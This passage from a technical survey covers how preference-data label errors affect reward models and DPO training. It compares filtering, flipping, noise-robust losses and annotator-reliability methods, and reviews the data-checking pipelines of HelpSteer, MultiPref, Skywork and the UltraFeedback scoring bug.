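This partly explains why some studies favour flipping. Wang and colleagues flipped the labels they had most reason to think were wrong. *RLTHF* flipped every label that its reward model contradicted. A DPO policy's win rate against its starting model rose from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR, though the second gain could be due to chance. Both studies show that flipping can beat leaving labels alone, but neither compared it directly with removing the same pairs.

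Some of the conflict remains. In PrefCleanBench, flipping HH-RLHF labels by reward gap did worse than leaving them alone, possibly because Yeh and Li also used the cleaned data for the imitation stage. Every mistaken flip would then have made the policy imitate the worse response before DPO began. *RLTHF* appears to have used the same starting model for both policies. The two studies also differed in base model and evaluation method. A fair test would train policies from the same starting model, with the same flagged pairs kept, removed or flipped, and have people judge the resulting policies.

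A developer can also combine the treatments. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), a pipeline for reward models that handle images as well as text, takes the negative-gap pairs and flips the labels of the half with the lowest gaps. It then removes any pair whose label still conflicts with its reward model, retrains the model on the rest, and repeats the process. A bias in the first reward model could affect which labels remain, and so grow stronger with each round.

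People can also relabel the doubtful pairs. In *RLTHF*, GPT-4o labels the data first, and people correct selected pairs with low reward gaps over several rounds. With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. However, the "human" labels in this test were the dataset's existing labels after the researchers flipped a quarter of them to match a reward model. That probably made them easier for another reward model to predict than fresh human labels would be.

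### How filtering removes minority preferences

A detector that flags unusual labels can't distinguish annotators' mistakes from their unusual tastes. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs with one label each. In 800 pairs, one response is correct, and annotators choose the wrong one 10% of the time. The other 200 pairs each contain a detailed response and a brief one. On these, 60% of annotators prefer detail, 40% prefer brevity, and nobody makes a mistake.

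| Type of pair | Labels matching the majority | Labels opposing it |
|---|---|---|
| One response is correct | 720 | 80 errors |
| A matter of taste | 120 | 80 real preferences |

A reward model that has learned the majority's choice on every pair would contradict 160 labels, half of them errors and half real preferences. If the developer removed or flipped all 160, the labels would all favor detailed responses. The correct reward gap on those pairs is 0.41, but training on the cleaned data would keep widening the model's gap. Agreement between the reward model and the labels would rise to 100%, so the developer might think the cleaning had worked.

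In real data, differences in taste may account for most of the disagreement between annotators. Yeh and colleagues attributed 28% of low-agreement pairs to subjectivity, 29% to different criteria and 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion. Yeh and Li warn that cleaning can remove minority viewpoints, but they didn't measure how often it does. Some methods treat such preferences as noise from the start. *CleanRM* (2026), for example, describes annotators who value emotional validation as potentially departing from the "true preference".

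Collecting several labels per pair can help distinguish errors from differences in taste. Suppose the developer in the example collects ten new labels on every flagged pair, each from a different person. On average, one of the ten will support the original label if it was an error, and four will if it was a matter of taste. Keeping only the flagged pairs where at least three new labels support the original would preserve about 67 of the 80 real preferences and only about 6 of the errors. This would take 1,600 new labels, more than the original dataset contained. The developer could relabel a sample first to see how much of what the filter removes is error.

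The developer should then train on all the labels for the pairs that turn out to be matters of taste, so that the reward model can learn the 60–40 split. Ten labels won't reveal every error. If 40% of annotators miss a false claim, the votes will look like a difference in taste, and someone would have to check the claim. Records of who gave each label would also help, because an annotator's careless mistakes, unlike a taste for brevity, should favour brief and detailed responses about equally.

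## Training methods that allow for wrong labels

A developer can keep all the suspect pairs and change the loss so that wrong labels do less damage. The methods differ mainly in how they set each label's influence on training.

### Label smoothing

The simplest method is label smoothing, which treats every label as probably right. With a smoothing rate of e, the loss on a pair is

(1 − e) · loss on the recorded label + e · loss on the reversed label

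Like the soft labels for graded preferences, label smoothing stops training from widening the reward gap past a set point, which is 2.2 for a smoothing rate of 10%. This limits how much one wrong label can change the model.

But smoothing further shrinks the gaps that random flips have already shrunk. In the earlier example, flipping 20% of the labels shrank a gap of 2.20 to 1.05. Smoothing at 20% has the same effect as a second round of flips, so the gap shrinks again, to 0.59.

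A fixed rate also treats clear and doubtful labels alike. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, instead give each pair its own soft label. They use the logistic function to convert the average gap across ten reward models, the same measure that reward-gap filtering uses, into a probability. In one pair, a user asked how to study efficiently, and the annotator chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of advice. The average gap is −5.86, so the soft label gives the chosen response a 0.3% chance of being the better one, which in effect reverses the label.

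Wang and colleagues report more stable training and better policies. However, the loss is lowest when the new model's gap equals the ten models' average, so the new model also learns any bias they share.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term of label smoothing instead of adding it, and rescale the result:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) · loss on the recorded label − e · loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2e)

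Here e is the flip rate, which the developer has to know. Let a be the loss on the correct label and b the loss on its opposite. The recorded label is correct with probability 1 − e and wrong with probability e, so the average corrected loss is

{(1 − e)[(1 − e)a − eb] + e[(1 − e)b − ea]} / (1 − 2e)

The terms in b cancel, leaving a · [(1 − e)² − e²] / (1 − 2e). Since (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e, the average equals a, the loss on clean labels. In the example above, the learned gap returns to 2.20.

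The price is variance. The difference between a and b is the size of the reward gap, so random flips give the corrected loss on a pair a variance of

e(1 − e) · gap² / (1 − 2e)²

For a gap of 1, this is 0.14 at a flip rate of 10%, 0.44 at 20%, 1.3 at 30% and 6 at 40%, and it grows without limit as the rate approaches 50%. Chowdhury and colleagues note that leaving out the division by 1 − 2e keeps the variance bounded without changing the best policy. But this shrinks the signal along with the noise, so it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. They prove that the method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as DPO does with clean labels, the same factor given earlier.

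They tested the loss by training GPT-2 to complete film reviews positively. A sentiment classifier labelled the pairs and later scored the policies' reviews from 0 to 1. With 40% of the labels flipped, the average scores were:

| Training | Clean labels | Flipped, ordinary loss | Flipped, label smoothing | Flipped, corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

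The flips were artificial, so the researchers knew the flip rate. The rate in HH-RLHF is unknown, so they tried four values and got the best results with 10%. The policy trained with that value beat those trained with ordinary DPO and with label smoothing.

The correction can make errors worse when the flip rate varies between pairs. It replaces each recorded share with (share − e) / (1 − 2e), where e is the assumed flip rate. In the earlier example, the true share for the better response was 90% on all pairs, but the recorded share was 82% on ordinary pairs and 42% on technical ones. Correcting both with the average flip rate of 20% gives 103% and 37%. A share can't exceed 100%, so the model would widen the reward gaps on ordinary pairs without limit. On technical pairs, the corrected share is further from 90% than the recorded one.

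### Estimating which labels are wrong

Two other methods estimate a separate flip rate for each annotator or each pair. Both put the flip formula inside the loss:

loss = −log[(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)]

where p is the model's probability that the recorded label is the true preference. *When Human Preferences Flip* proves that, with accurate flip rates and unlimited data, this loss leads to the same model as training on clean labels.

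The losses differ most on labels that contradict the model. At a flip rate of 20%, a label pushes the reward gap towards the chosen response with this force:

| Model's probability for the label | Ordinary | Label smoothing | Corrected loss | Flip formula in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

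With the corrected loss, the labels that disagree most with the reward model's predictions have the largest effect on training, so correct labels elsewhere have to outweigh the mistakes. With the flip formula in the loss, such labels have little effect. This protects the model from labeling errors, but also makes it slow to learn when the annotator is right and its prediction is wrong.

RE-PO, by Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimates a reliability η for each annotator, which is one minus that person's flip rate. It uses expectation-maximization, a procedure that alternates between estimating something hidden and refitting the model:

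1. Estimate the probability w that each label is right, w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].
2. Train the policy with a weight of w on the recorded label and 1 − w on its reverse.
3. Move each annotator's reliability towards the average w of their labels, and repeat.

If an annotator is 90% reliable and the model gives the label a 50% chance of being right, then w, RE-PO's estimate of that chance, is 90%. If the model gives the label only a 5% chance, w falls to 32%. In one example, a prompt asked for only a topic number. The chosen response gave the right number followed by a long list of unrelated problems, while the rejected one gave the same number and a short explanation. RE-PO estimated the chance that this label was right at about 4%.

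The labels alone may not be enough to estimate reliability. If 74% of labels favor one response, the true preference could be 90% with 20% of labels wrong, or 74% with no errors, so the estimate also has to use the model's own predictions. Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO finds the true reliabilities if those predictions already match people's true preferences. They acknowledge that the method could fail if the starting model is badly misaligned.

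They trained policies on data built from UltraFeedback's prompts and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length:

| Training method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| DPO with the corrected loss | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5% | 44.1% |

The data didn't identify annotators, so RE-PO estimated a single reliability for the whole dataset. The 7-point gain for Mistral-7B was achieved with that estimate starting at 90%. Starting it at 55%, 75% or 99% gave win rates of about 31%, so more than half of the gain depended on a setting that a developer would have to tune.

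*When Human Preferences Flip* introduces FA-DPO, which estimates a flip rate for each pair. A logistic regression predicts the rate from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their text is, and their rewards. Training alternates between the regression and the policy. If the estimated rate is above 50%, training pushes the policy towards the rejected response.

To test FA-DPO, the researchers flipped labels in UltraFeedback according to a rule based on similar features and trained Pythia-1B, a small language model. The table shows accuracy on unflipped test pairs. It includes *ROPO*, which combines filtering with a loss that reduces the influence of uncertain pairs.

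| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| Label smoothing | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% |
| Corrected loss | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| *ROPO* | 70.8% | 58.9% | 54.1% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

At 40%, the corrected loss did worse than guessing, which fits the problem with varying flip rates. FA-DPO's lead is large, but the test favours it because the flips followed a consistent rule. Its estimated flip rates had a correlation of 0.94 with the real ones, even though the researchers restricted it to the length features. Human mistakes may be much harder to predict from length. With no added flips, FA-DPO improved accuracy, but its policy's win rate against the starting model was about the same as ordinary DPO's (66.9% versus 67.0%).

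### Learning reliability from repeated labels

When several people label each pair, a developer can estimate reliability from their votes without relying on a model's predictions. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents RGPO, which does this with a statistical method from 1979. The method estimates how often each annotator records A, B or a tie for each possible true label. It then uses these rates to infer the true label of each pair, re-estimates the rates from the inferred labels, and repeats.

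A reliable annotator's label can outweigh the labels of two unreliable ones. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and chooses A, while two who are right 60% of the time choose B. If we ignore ties and assume independent errors, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) · (0.4/0.6)² = 4, so the probability that A is better is 80%.

RGPO then gives pairs more weight in DPO when reliable annotators agree on them. On MultiPref, it raised Llama-3-8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%. The weights account for only 0.8 points of this gain, since the win rate was 37.5% without them.

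RGPO also dropped the 29% of MultiPref pairs that it inferred to be ties, compared with 12% for ordinary voting. Some of the gain may come from dropping those pairs rather than from identifying reliable annotators. As a partial check, Huang and colleagues dropped the pairs on which annotators had been least confident, which gave a win rate of 36.1%.

Their results on HelpSteer2 raise the same doubt. The dataset doesn't identify annotators, so they treated all the first-listed scores as one person's, all the second-listed scores as another's, and so on. Llama-3-8B's win rate still rose from 28.8% to 31.8%. They argue that the positions capture real differences in scoring, but dropping ties and giving split votes less weight could also help, and neither requires knowing who voted.

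### Leaving some ratings unmatched

SelectiveRM, the method Pan and colleagues propose, trains a reward model on ratings of single responses, not on pairs. It matches recorded ratings to the model's predictions, and each match has a cost:

cost = distance between the two responses' embeddings + difference between the rating and the prediction

A correct rating is easy to match because the model predicts a similar rating for that response or ones like it. A wrong rating is harder to match because the model's predictions for similar responses differ from it, and the predictions closest to it belong to dissimilar responses. The developer sets the share of the data that the method must match, and training ignores the rest. A good setting is about 1 minus the flip rate. The ignored ratings can change at every step, so a rating left out early can return later.

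Pan and colleagues flipped some training labels and measured the mean squared error on unflipped test data. On HelpSteer, SelectiveRM reduced the error from 0.083 with ordinary training to 0.063. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it reduced the error by about a third, to 0.057. The method worked almost as well without the embedding distance, so most of the gain came from leaving data out. Policies trained with its rewards were also slightly safer, scoring 0.745 instead of 0.727 on one benchmark with Qwen2.5-7B. Pan and colleagues caution that the method assumes correct ratings are more consistent across similar responses than wrong ones, and that systematic errors can violate this assumption.

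### What each method needs to know

| Method | Flip rate | Annotator identities | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | Chosen by hand | Not needed | One per pair |
| Corrected loss | Known or tuned | Not needed | One per pair |
| Soft labels | Replaced by ten reward models' average gap | Not needed | One per pair |
| RE-PO | Estimated from a starting guess | Optional | One per pair |
| FA-DPO | Estimated from features of the pair | Not needed | One per pair |
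| RGPO | Estimated from the votes | Needed, or a substitute | Several per pair |
| SelectiveRM | Known or tuned | Not needed | One rating per response |

When each pair has one anonymous label, RE-PO has the best evidence from data without artificially flipped labels, though its results depend on tuning. When the annotators are identified, a developer can use either RE-PO or RGPO. On MultiPref with Llama-3-8B, RE-PO beat its DPO baseline by 4.4 points and RGPO beat its own DPO baseline by 2.8, but the two studies trained their models differently, so these results don't establish which method is better.

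### When most annotators are wrong

None of these methods can recover the correct preference when every annotator gets it wrong. If everyone prefers a fluent false answer to a correct one, their labels look the same as correct ones. FA-DPO might show that the labels depend on length, but this dependence could be a bias or a real preference.

Having one annotator who sees the error may not be enough to correct it. Suppose four annotators all choose the false answer on the same 20% of pairs and the correct one on the rest, while a fifth is always right. RGPO assumes annotators make mistakes independently, so it takes agreement as evidence of being right and would treat the four matching votes as the truth. It would estimate the four annotators' reliability at 100% and the fifth's at 80%, the reverse of their true accuracy.

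Unusual tastes cause a similar problem. Suppose an annotator labels only pairs where 60% of people prefer a detailed response and 40% a brief one, and always picks the brief one. RE-PO starts this annotator's reliability at 90%. Even if the model has correctly learned the 60–40 split, full updates would lower the reliability to 86% after one update and 44% after six. Once it is below 50%, every choice of a brief response counts as evidence that the detailed one is better. An annotator who also labelled many uncontested pairs would keep a higher score, but their taste would still lower it.

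On MultiPref, RE-PO assigned a minority of the 227 annotators clearly lower reliability than the rest, whatever starting value the researchers chose. The researchers interpret these annotators as noisy, but didn't check whether the annotators were careless or just had different preferences. Huang and colleagues say their inferred preference isn't meant to impose one correct answer, but each pair they keep still trains the policy to favor one response over the other.

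If four of five annotators chose the wrong response and the fifth chose the right one, a developer could find this out with a few pairs that have verified answers. Matters of taste have no verified answer, so the developer would need to leave those pairs uncorrected or train a separate reward model for each group of annotators.

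## How training pipelines check their preference data

Filters and noise-tolerant losses work on existing labels. Developers can also try to collect better labels by choosing annotators carefully, asking several people about each pair, or reviewing annotators' work. Nvidia and Skywork AI have described such checks in detail, but most developers of leading chatbots have published very little about theirs.

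### The early pipelines

OpenAI's 2020 summarization project used about 64,000 comparisons. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* cites 76% agreement for that project, slightly more than the 73% for InstructGPT.

Anthropic released HH-RLHF in April 2022. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that it relied on crowdworkers, with limited quality controls, to compare responses from a few fairly weak models. The 50 people in Wu's experiment on swapped choices matched the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 63% for Anthropic's own researchers.

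Meta collected over a million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023. Its reward models were still improving at 2.9 million training examples, a total that probably includes public datasets. Meta also found that annotators agreed less when the two responses were closer in quality. This becomes a bigger problem as models improve, because fewer responses are obviously bad.

### Four recent pipelines

Later projects put more effort into each pair. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia's 10,681 pairs were collected, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* describes a successor with 40,476. The table compares them with MultiPref and *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

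| | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3-Preference | MultiPref | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | About 1,000 people in the US | Over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions | Crowdworkers and experts | Fewer than 20 people, plus AI judges |
| Selection | Fluent English, screening by the vendor | Degree for science, work experience for code, fluency for other languages | Two crowdworkers and two experts per pair | Trained staff and some of the researchers |
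| Labels per pair | 3–5 | 3–5 | 4 | A human decision or a combined AI verdict |
| Scale | Five-point scores for each response | Six grades of preference | Slight or significant preference | Chosen or rejected |
| Ties | Equal scores | No such option | Allowed | Annotators discard pairs they can't decide |
| Agreement | Kappa of 0.47 at first, 0.79 after filtering | Kappa of 0.89 after filtering | Kappa of 0.27 without filtering | 76–81% when people relabelled pairs without AI tools |
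| Filter | Drops pairs with widely differing scores | Drops pairs with widely differing preferences | None in the individual labels | Reward models and AI judges check the labels |
| Release | Combined scores, then individual labels | All 40,476 pairs, including near-ties | Individual labels | Eight reward models |

None of the agreement figures is a test–retest rate. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* figure comes closest, because people labelled pairs that already had a human label. But the original annotators had used AI tools and search engines, so the two labels could differ because the annotators had different information.

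### How HelpSteer2 raised its agreement

Nvidia began with three annotators per sample and added two more if their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Samples had 3.41 annotators on average, so about a fifth of them needed the extra two. Nvidia then kept the three scores that agreed most.

Nvidia's vendor, Scale AI, had people review every annotation at least twice. It also removed the work of annotators who often disagreed with others. Nvidia then dropped a pair if the remaining helpfulness scores for either response differed by more than two points, which removed about 10% of samples. The final dataset excluded about half of all the annotations.

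Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706 after the improvements, and to 0.791 after the last filter. Clearer guidelines may have contributed to the first increase by making annotators more consistent, but discarding scores that disagreed also contributed. The second increase came entirely from removing samples.

Keeping only the most similar labels can make annotators seem to agree when they don't. Suppose five annotators toss coins to choose between two responses. At least three of them will always make the same choice, so keeping the three most similar labels would raise agreement from 50% to 100% and kappa from 0 to 1. Selection raises kappa in the same way with real annotators, although they don't choose at random and Nvidia's five-point scores don't guarantee three identical answers.

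The final filter also misses some strong disagreements. Suppose one annotator gives response A a score of 3 and response B a score of 1, and another gives A a 1 and B a 3. The annotators have opposite preferences, but their scores for each response differ by only two points, so the filter keeps the pair.

Kappa can be low even when annotators are careful. HelpSteer2's final kappa for coherence was only 0.428, but the average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4. When scores cluster near the top of the scale, more agreement is expected by chance, which lowers kappa.

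Nvidia trained a reward model built on Llama 3 70B on HelpSteer2, and it scored 88.8% on RewardBench. The same base model scored 73.9% when trained on HH-RLHF, which has about 16 times as many pairs, and 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response. These results are good evidence for HelpSteer2 as a whole, but they don't show how much the extra annotators or the filters helped, because HelpSteer2 also used different prompts and responses from stronger models.

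### Filtering in HelpSteer3

Nvidia later asked annotators to compare the HelpSteer2 responses directly. The resulting dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, has 9,125 pairs and a kappa of 0.878. HelpSteer3 uses the same procedure on a wider range of tasks:

1. Three to five annotators choose a grade from −3, meaning the first response is much better, to 3, meaning the second is much better. There is no zero. Annotators also write a short reason, and may search the web but not use an AI model.
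2. If anyone says that neither response is valid, Nvidia drops the pair.
3. Nvidia keeps the three grades that agree most, and drops the pair if they differ by more than two.
4. The average of the three grades, rounded to a whole number, becomes the label. Pairs that round to zero stay in the released dataset, but Nvidia doesn't use them to train reward models.

Under these rules, the reward model trains only on pairs where all three remaining annotators chose the same response. Because the scale has no zero, the only opposite grades within two points of each other are −1 and 1. If the three annotators disagree about which response is better, their average must be a third or minus a third, which rounds to zero, so the pair is excluded.

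Nvidia's filtering can hide disagreement between annotators. If five people give grades of 2, 2, 2, −2 and −2, Nvidia keeps the three 2s and records a clear preference for the second response. The reward model then learns from that label as if all five had agreed, though only three preferred the second response.

A label of zero in HelpSteer3 means that annotators had slight preferences in opposite directions. They had no option to rate two responses as equally good.

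How strongly annotators say they prefer a response may depend on which vendor managed them. Grades for general, science and coding prompts, which Scale AI handled, cluster around −2 and 2, while grades for multilingual prompts, which a vendor called Translated handled, cluster around zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. A developer who uses grades to set reward margins should first check whether a 2 means the same thing across vendors.

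They also used the average grade to check for position bias. Across the dataset it was −0.003, so annotators had almost no tendency to favour the first or second response. For code it was −0.128, a small tilt towards the first response. With 8,857 pairs, that is about six standard errors from zero, so the tilt is unlikely to be chance, but it could come from which models' responses appeared first rather than from position bias.

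### What MultiPref keeps

MultiPref keeps all four annotators' judgments, so its kappa of 0.27 includes every disagreement. It can't be compared directly with HelpSteer3's 0.89, which excludes most disagreements.

The individual labels also show how strongly people disagreed. *Diverging Preferences* reports that on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator significantly preferred one response while at least one other significantly preferred the alternative. Releasing individual labels has also let other researchers compare experts with crowdworkers, estimate annotators' reliability and test training on split votes, all without collecting new data.

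### How Skywork combined people and AI judges

Skywork AI collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and ended up training its main reward models on 26 million of them. AI models had written the prompts or responses in over 99% of the 40 million. The process worked as follows:

1. **Starting set.** Skywork began with 80,000 pairs from its earlier dataset. AI models described each pair, including whether the preference was objective, how controversial it was and how to judge it. People checked these descriptions and labelled pairs using search engines and AI tools, but had to make the final decision themselves. Their labels formed the "gold" set. Labels from AI judges formed the "silver" set.
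2. **Training and testing.** Skywork trained a reward model on the silver set and tested it on the gold set.
3. **Finding similar pairs.** The pipeline then looked for new pairs like the ones the reward model found difficult. If the model gave the gold label a probability of 50% or less, the pipeline retrieved up to eight similar pairs. At 60% it retrieved up to four, and at 90% only one.
4. **Labelling.** Several AI judges labelled the new pairs after seeing similar examples with human labels. Each judge answered more than once, and Skywork combined the results. People labelled more pairs for the gold set.
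5. **Repeating.** Skywork ran eight rounds of training, retrieval and labelling, using just under a million pairs.
6. **Scaling up.** For the remaining pairs, Skywork kept a label if its best reward model gave it more than a 50% chance of being right. Otherwise AI judges decided. In a second filter, a label had to match a reward model trained only on human-verified data, and also either the AI judges or the best reward model. About 5 million pairs passed this filter.

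The human work took around nine months at 2,000–3,000 labels a week, which suggests a total of roughly 80,000–120,000 labels. At Skywork's estimate of $0.10–0.70 each, they would have cost between $8,000 and $82,000.

As with other filters that use a reward model, any bias in Skywork's best model affects which labels pass the filter. The human-verified reward model offers some protection, but it can have the same bias. Skywork reports 86% agreement for the labels its two-model filter kept and 92% for those it flipped.

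### What Skywork's experiments show

In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting set didn't improve the reward model. A model trained on 290,000 curated pairs beat the best previous open reward model, which was almost nine times its size.

Skywork also compared kinds of curation in the first round. Filtering with AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points. Filtering with human annotation raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Showing the AI judges similar examples with human labels raised the score by 0.9 points over using AI judges without those examples.

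The most useful experiment for other developers varied the help that annotators received. The starting model scored 71.0. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the score to 71.4. Adding the AI-written descriptions raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure, with search and AI tools, raised it to 74.2. Each version used a different subset of pairs, and reward models trained on those subsets had already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain could be noise. The 3.2-point gain is much too large to be noise.

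Skywork then measured how often different methods reproduced the gold labels. AI judges alone matched 75% of the labels on objective pairs and 63% on subjective pairs. People without AI tools matched 81% and 76%, and AI judges guided by people matched 87% and 77%. Adding similar examples raised the guided judges' results to 93% and 84%. This test favours the guided methods, because the annotators who created the gold labels had used similar guidance.

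The gains may also partly reflect what the benchmarks measure. Annotators prioritized objective pairs and discarded ones they couldn't decide, and the researchers noticed that benchmark pairs tend to have clear answers too. They acknowledge that following a guideline for each pair could suppress minority preferences. A reward model could improve on these benchmarks while getting worse at judging poems or personal advice.

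One result supports reversing the labels on rejected pairs instead of discarding the pairs. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks when it trained on the 26 million curated pairs. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6. Skywork didn't examine those pairs closely, so it isn't clear whether the gain came from correcting mistakes, adding more varied prompts or matching the preferences built into the benchmarks.

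### The UltraFeedback scoring error

UltraFeedback contains two sets of judgments from GPT-4. In one, GPT-4 wrote a critique of each response and gave it an overall score out of 10. In the other, it rated each response separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. The developers of Zephyr-7B, an open chatbot, used the overall scores to choose the preferred responses.

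Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, found the error while browsing the dataset. Its staff sorted the preferred responses by score and read the ones at the top. Many had a perfect 10 but a very negative critique.

*Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023), a bug report from 27 November 2023, describes what Argilla knew of the cause. Some responses that should have had the lowest score, 1 or less, had a high score instead, often 10, so a terrible response could become the preferred one. The European Open Source AI Index dates the dataset's release to September 2023, so the error went unnoticed for roughly two months.

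Argilla's staff used a sentiment classifier to look for negative critiques with high scores. They found about 1,800 likely errors. The company later put the number at around 2,000, about 3% of the dataset's 64,000 prompts.

This is much smaller than the "nearly half" that Wu attributes to correcting the bug. Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* explains the larger figure. Before the scores were fixed, Argilla switched to the average of GPT-4's four separate ratings, which changed the preferred response for about half of the prompts. The bug can account for only a small part of those changes.

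The switch revealed a bigger problem than the bug, which was that GPT-4 had judged the same four responses in two ways and the two methods picked different winners about half of the time. Random picks would differ 75% of the time. *Helpful or Safe?* argues that reducing UltraFeedback's several ratings to a single winner involves a choice about which values matter most.

Argilla then used its version of the data to train a chatbot called Notus, with the same recipe as Zephyr. Notus won 91.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 90.6% for Zephyr, and scored 7.30 on MT-Bench, another chatbot benchmark, against Zephyr's 7.34. Differences this small could be chance. Changing half of the preferred responses had little effect on either score, so a developer who relied on these benchmarks probably wouldn't have found the bug.

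A simple consistency check would have revealed a problem with one dataset's scores. More positive critiques should go with higher scores, and the correlation between the two was 0.35 across nearly the whole dataset, but −0.60 among the roughly 10,000 top-scoring responses. The automatic check still needed human supervision, because the classifier rated one critique as 99% positive even though it began by saying that the response hadn't followed the instruction.

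Reading a few of the top-scoring responses would also have exposed the errors. About 18% of those responses seem to have been errors, so a random sample of 20 would have had a 98% chance of including at least one. For a random sample of 20 from the whole dataset, the chance would have been less than half.

Argilla later learned that UltraFeedback includes prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures whether models repeat false beliefs. Models trained on UltraFeedback may therefore get misleadingly high scores on that benchmark. Skywork checked its data for this kind of overlap by looking for matching 13-word sequences. It then reviewed the matches, because about 23% were only common phrases.

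### Checks with evidence and checks by custom

Skywork's experiments are the best evidence here that checking human labels improves a reward model. They support checking public data before adding it and giving annotators specific guidance and tools for verifying facts and code. The evidence comes from one pipeline and from benchmark scores, so the comparison would be worth repeating with policies.

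The UltraFeedback error is a strong reason to read extreme examples and compare scores with written explanations. These checks take little effort and can find faults that affect thousands of pairs. It is harder to show that they improve the final chatbot, as Notus illustrates, but fixing a reversed score is justified even without a benchmark gain.

For several common checks, the evidence is much weaker:

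- **Screening annotators.** It makes sense to require programmers to judge code. General screening has less support. InstructGPT's unscreened annotators agreed with each other slightly more often than its screened ones did, though agreement doesn't show which group was more accurate.
- **Dropping contested pairs.** This always raises agreement, but its effect on training depends on the data. Earlier experiments found that keeping only clear pairs could improve a policy, while keeping only unanimous toxicity ratings removed most of the benefit of training.
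- **Asking for written reasons.** Reasons help reviewers spot misunderstandings, but people in Wu's experiment wrote plausible ones for choices they hadn't made.
- **Collecting three to five labels.** More labels reduce random error and reveal disagreement. Nvidia's approach gives up some of the second benefit by discarding the outlying labels.

Nvidia could test its filter fairly easily. It could train one reward model on every annotation for a set of pairs, another on the three annotations that agree most for each pair, and a third on three chosen at random for each pair. People could then judge policies trained with each reward model. The random selection would separate the effect of choosing labels by agreement from the effect of having fewer labels.

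### What developers disclose

Outsiders can examine these choices only because the developers published them. Djuhera and colleagues note that most frontier model developers don't disclose their preference pairs. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* found that technical reports emphasize the quality of preference data but give few or no details about it.

Even companies that release their models' weights may reveal little about their preference labels. Wang, Dong and colleagues point out that Meta reported 10 million samples for Llama 3 but combined the preference data with examples for supervised training, so the total doesn't show how many preference pairs Meta used, how many people judged each one, or how often they agreed. The developers of InternLM2-Reward, a family of open reward models, used 2.4 million pairs that they kept private.

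Secrecy about preference data makes it hard to tell whether the best chatbots depend on unusually good data or on something else. It also concentrates public research on a few datasets. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 16 of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. An unnoticed error in one popular dataset can therefore affect many models that appear to be independent.

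Without releasing private conversations, a developer could publish the number of labels per pair, agreement before and after filtering, the share of pairs removed, and the results of repeating some comparisons. Agreement before filtering is especially important because the examples from Nvidia show how different agreement can be after filtering.

### How far AI has replaced human comparisons

In some open pipelines, AI judges now supply far more labels than people do. Skywork trained its main reward models on at least about 200 times as many pairs as its staff labelled. All the judgments in UltraFeedback and Nectar, another public dataset, came from GPT-4.

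AI labels are cheap, but they bring the labelling model's mistakes and biases into the data. Wang, Zeng and colleagues note that GPT-4 scored only 86% on RewardBench and tends to favour its own responses. OpenAI's terms also restrict some commercial uses of data labelled by GPT-4, which gives companies another reason to pay human annotators.

Skywork's poor result for AI judges working alone may be out of date. The company used models from 2024 and 2025, and couldn't afford to run the strongest reasoning models on all its data. On JudgeBench, which tests judgments about correctness, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.2% with high reasoning effort, while GPT-4o scored 59.8%. Skywork's best reward model scored 83.4%. Much stronger models are available now, so developers should repeat the comparison before assuming that these tasks still need people.

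Some tasks don't need preference labels. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the correct one or run tests on code, and developers can use the result directly as a reward. These rewards avoid disagreements over style, but they measure only what the program tests. Code can pass every test and still be hard to read, which is why HelpSteer3's annotators also considered comments and coding style.

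Written rubrics extend this approach to tasks without a single correct answer. A rubric lists requirements for a response, such as answering the question, mentioning an important risk and staying within a word limit, and an AI judge checks each one. LMUnit, a reward model that works this way, scored 82.1% on RewardBench 2, close to the 84.1% for Skywork's main 8-billion-parameter model.

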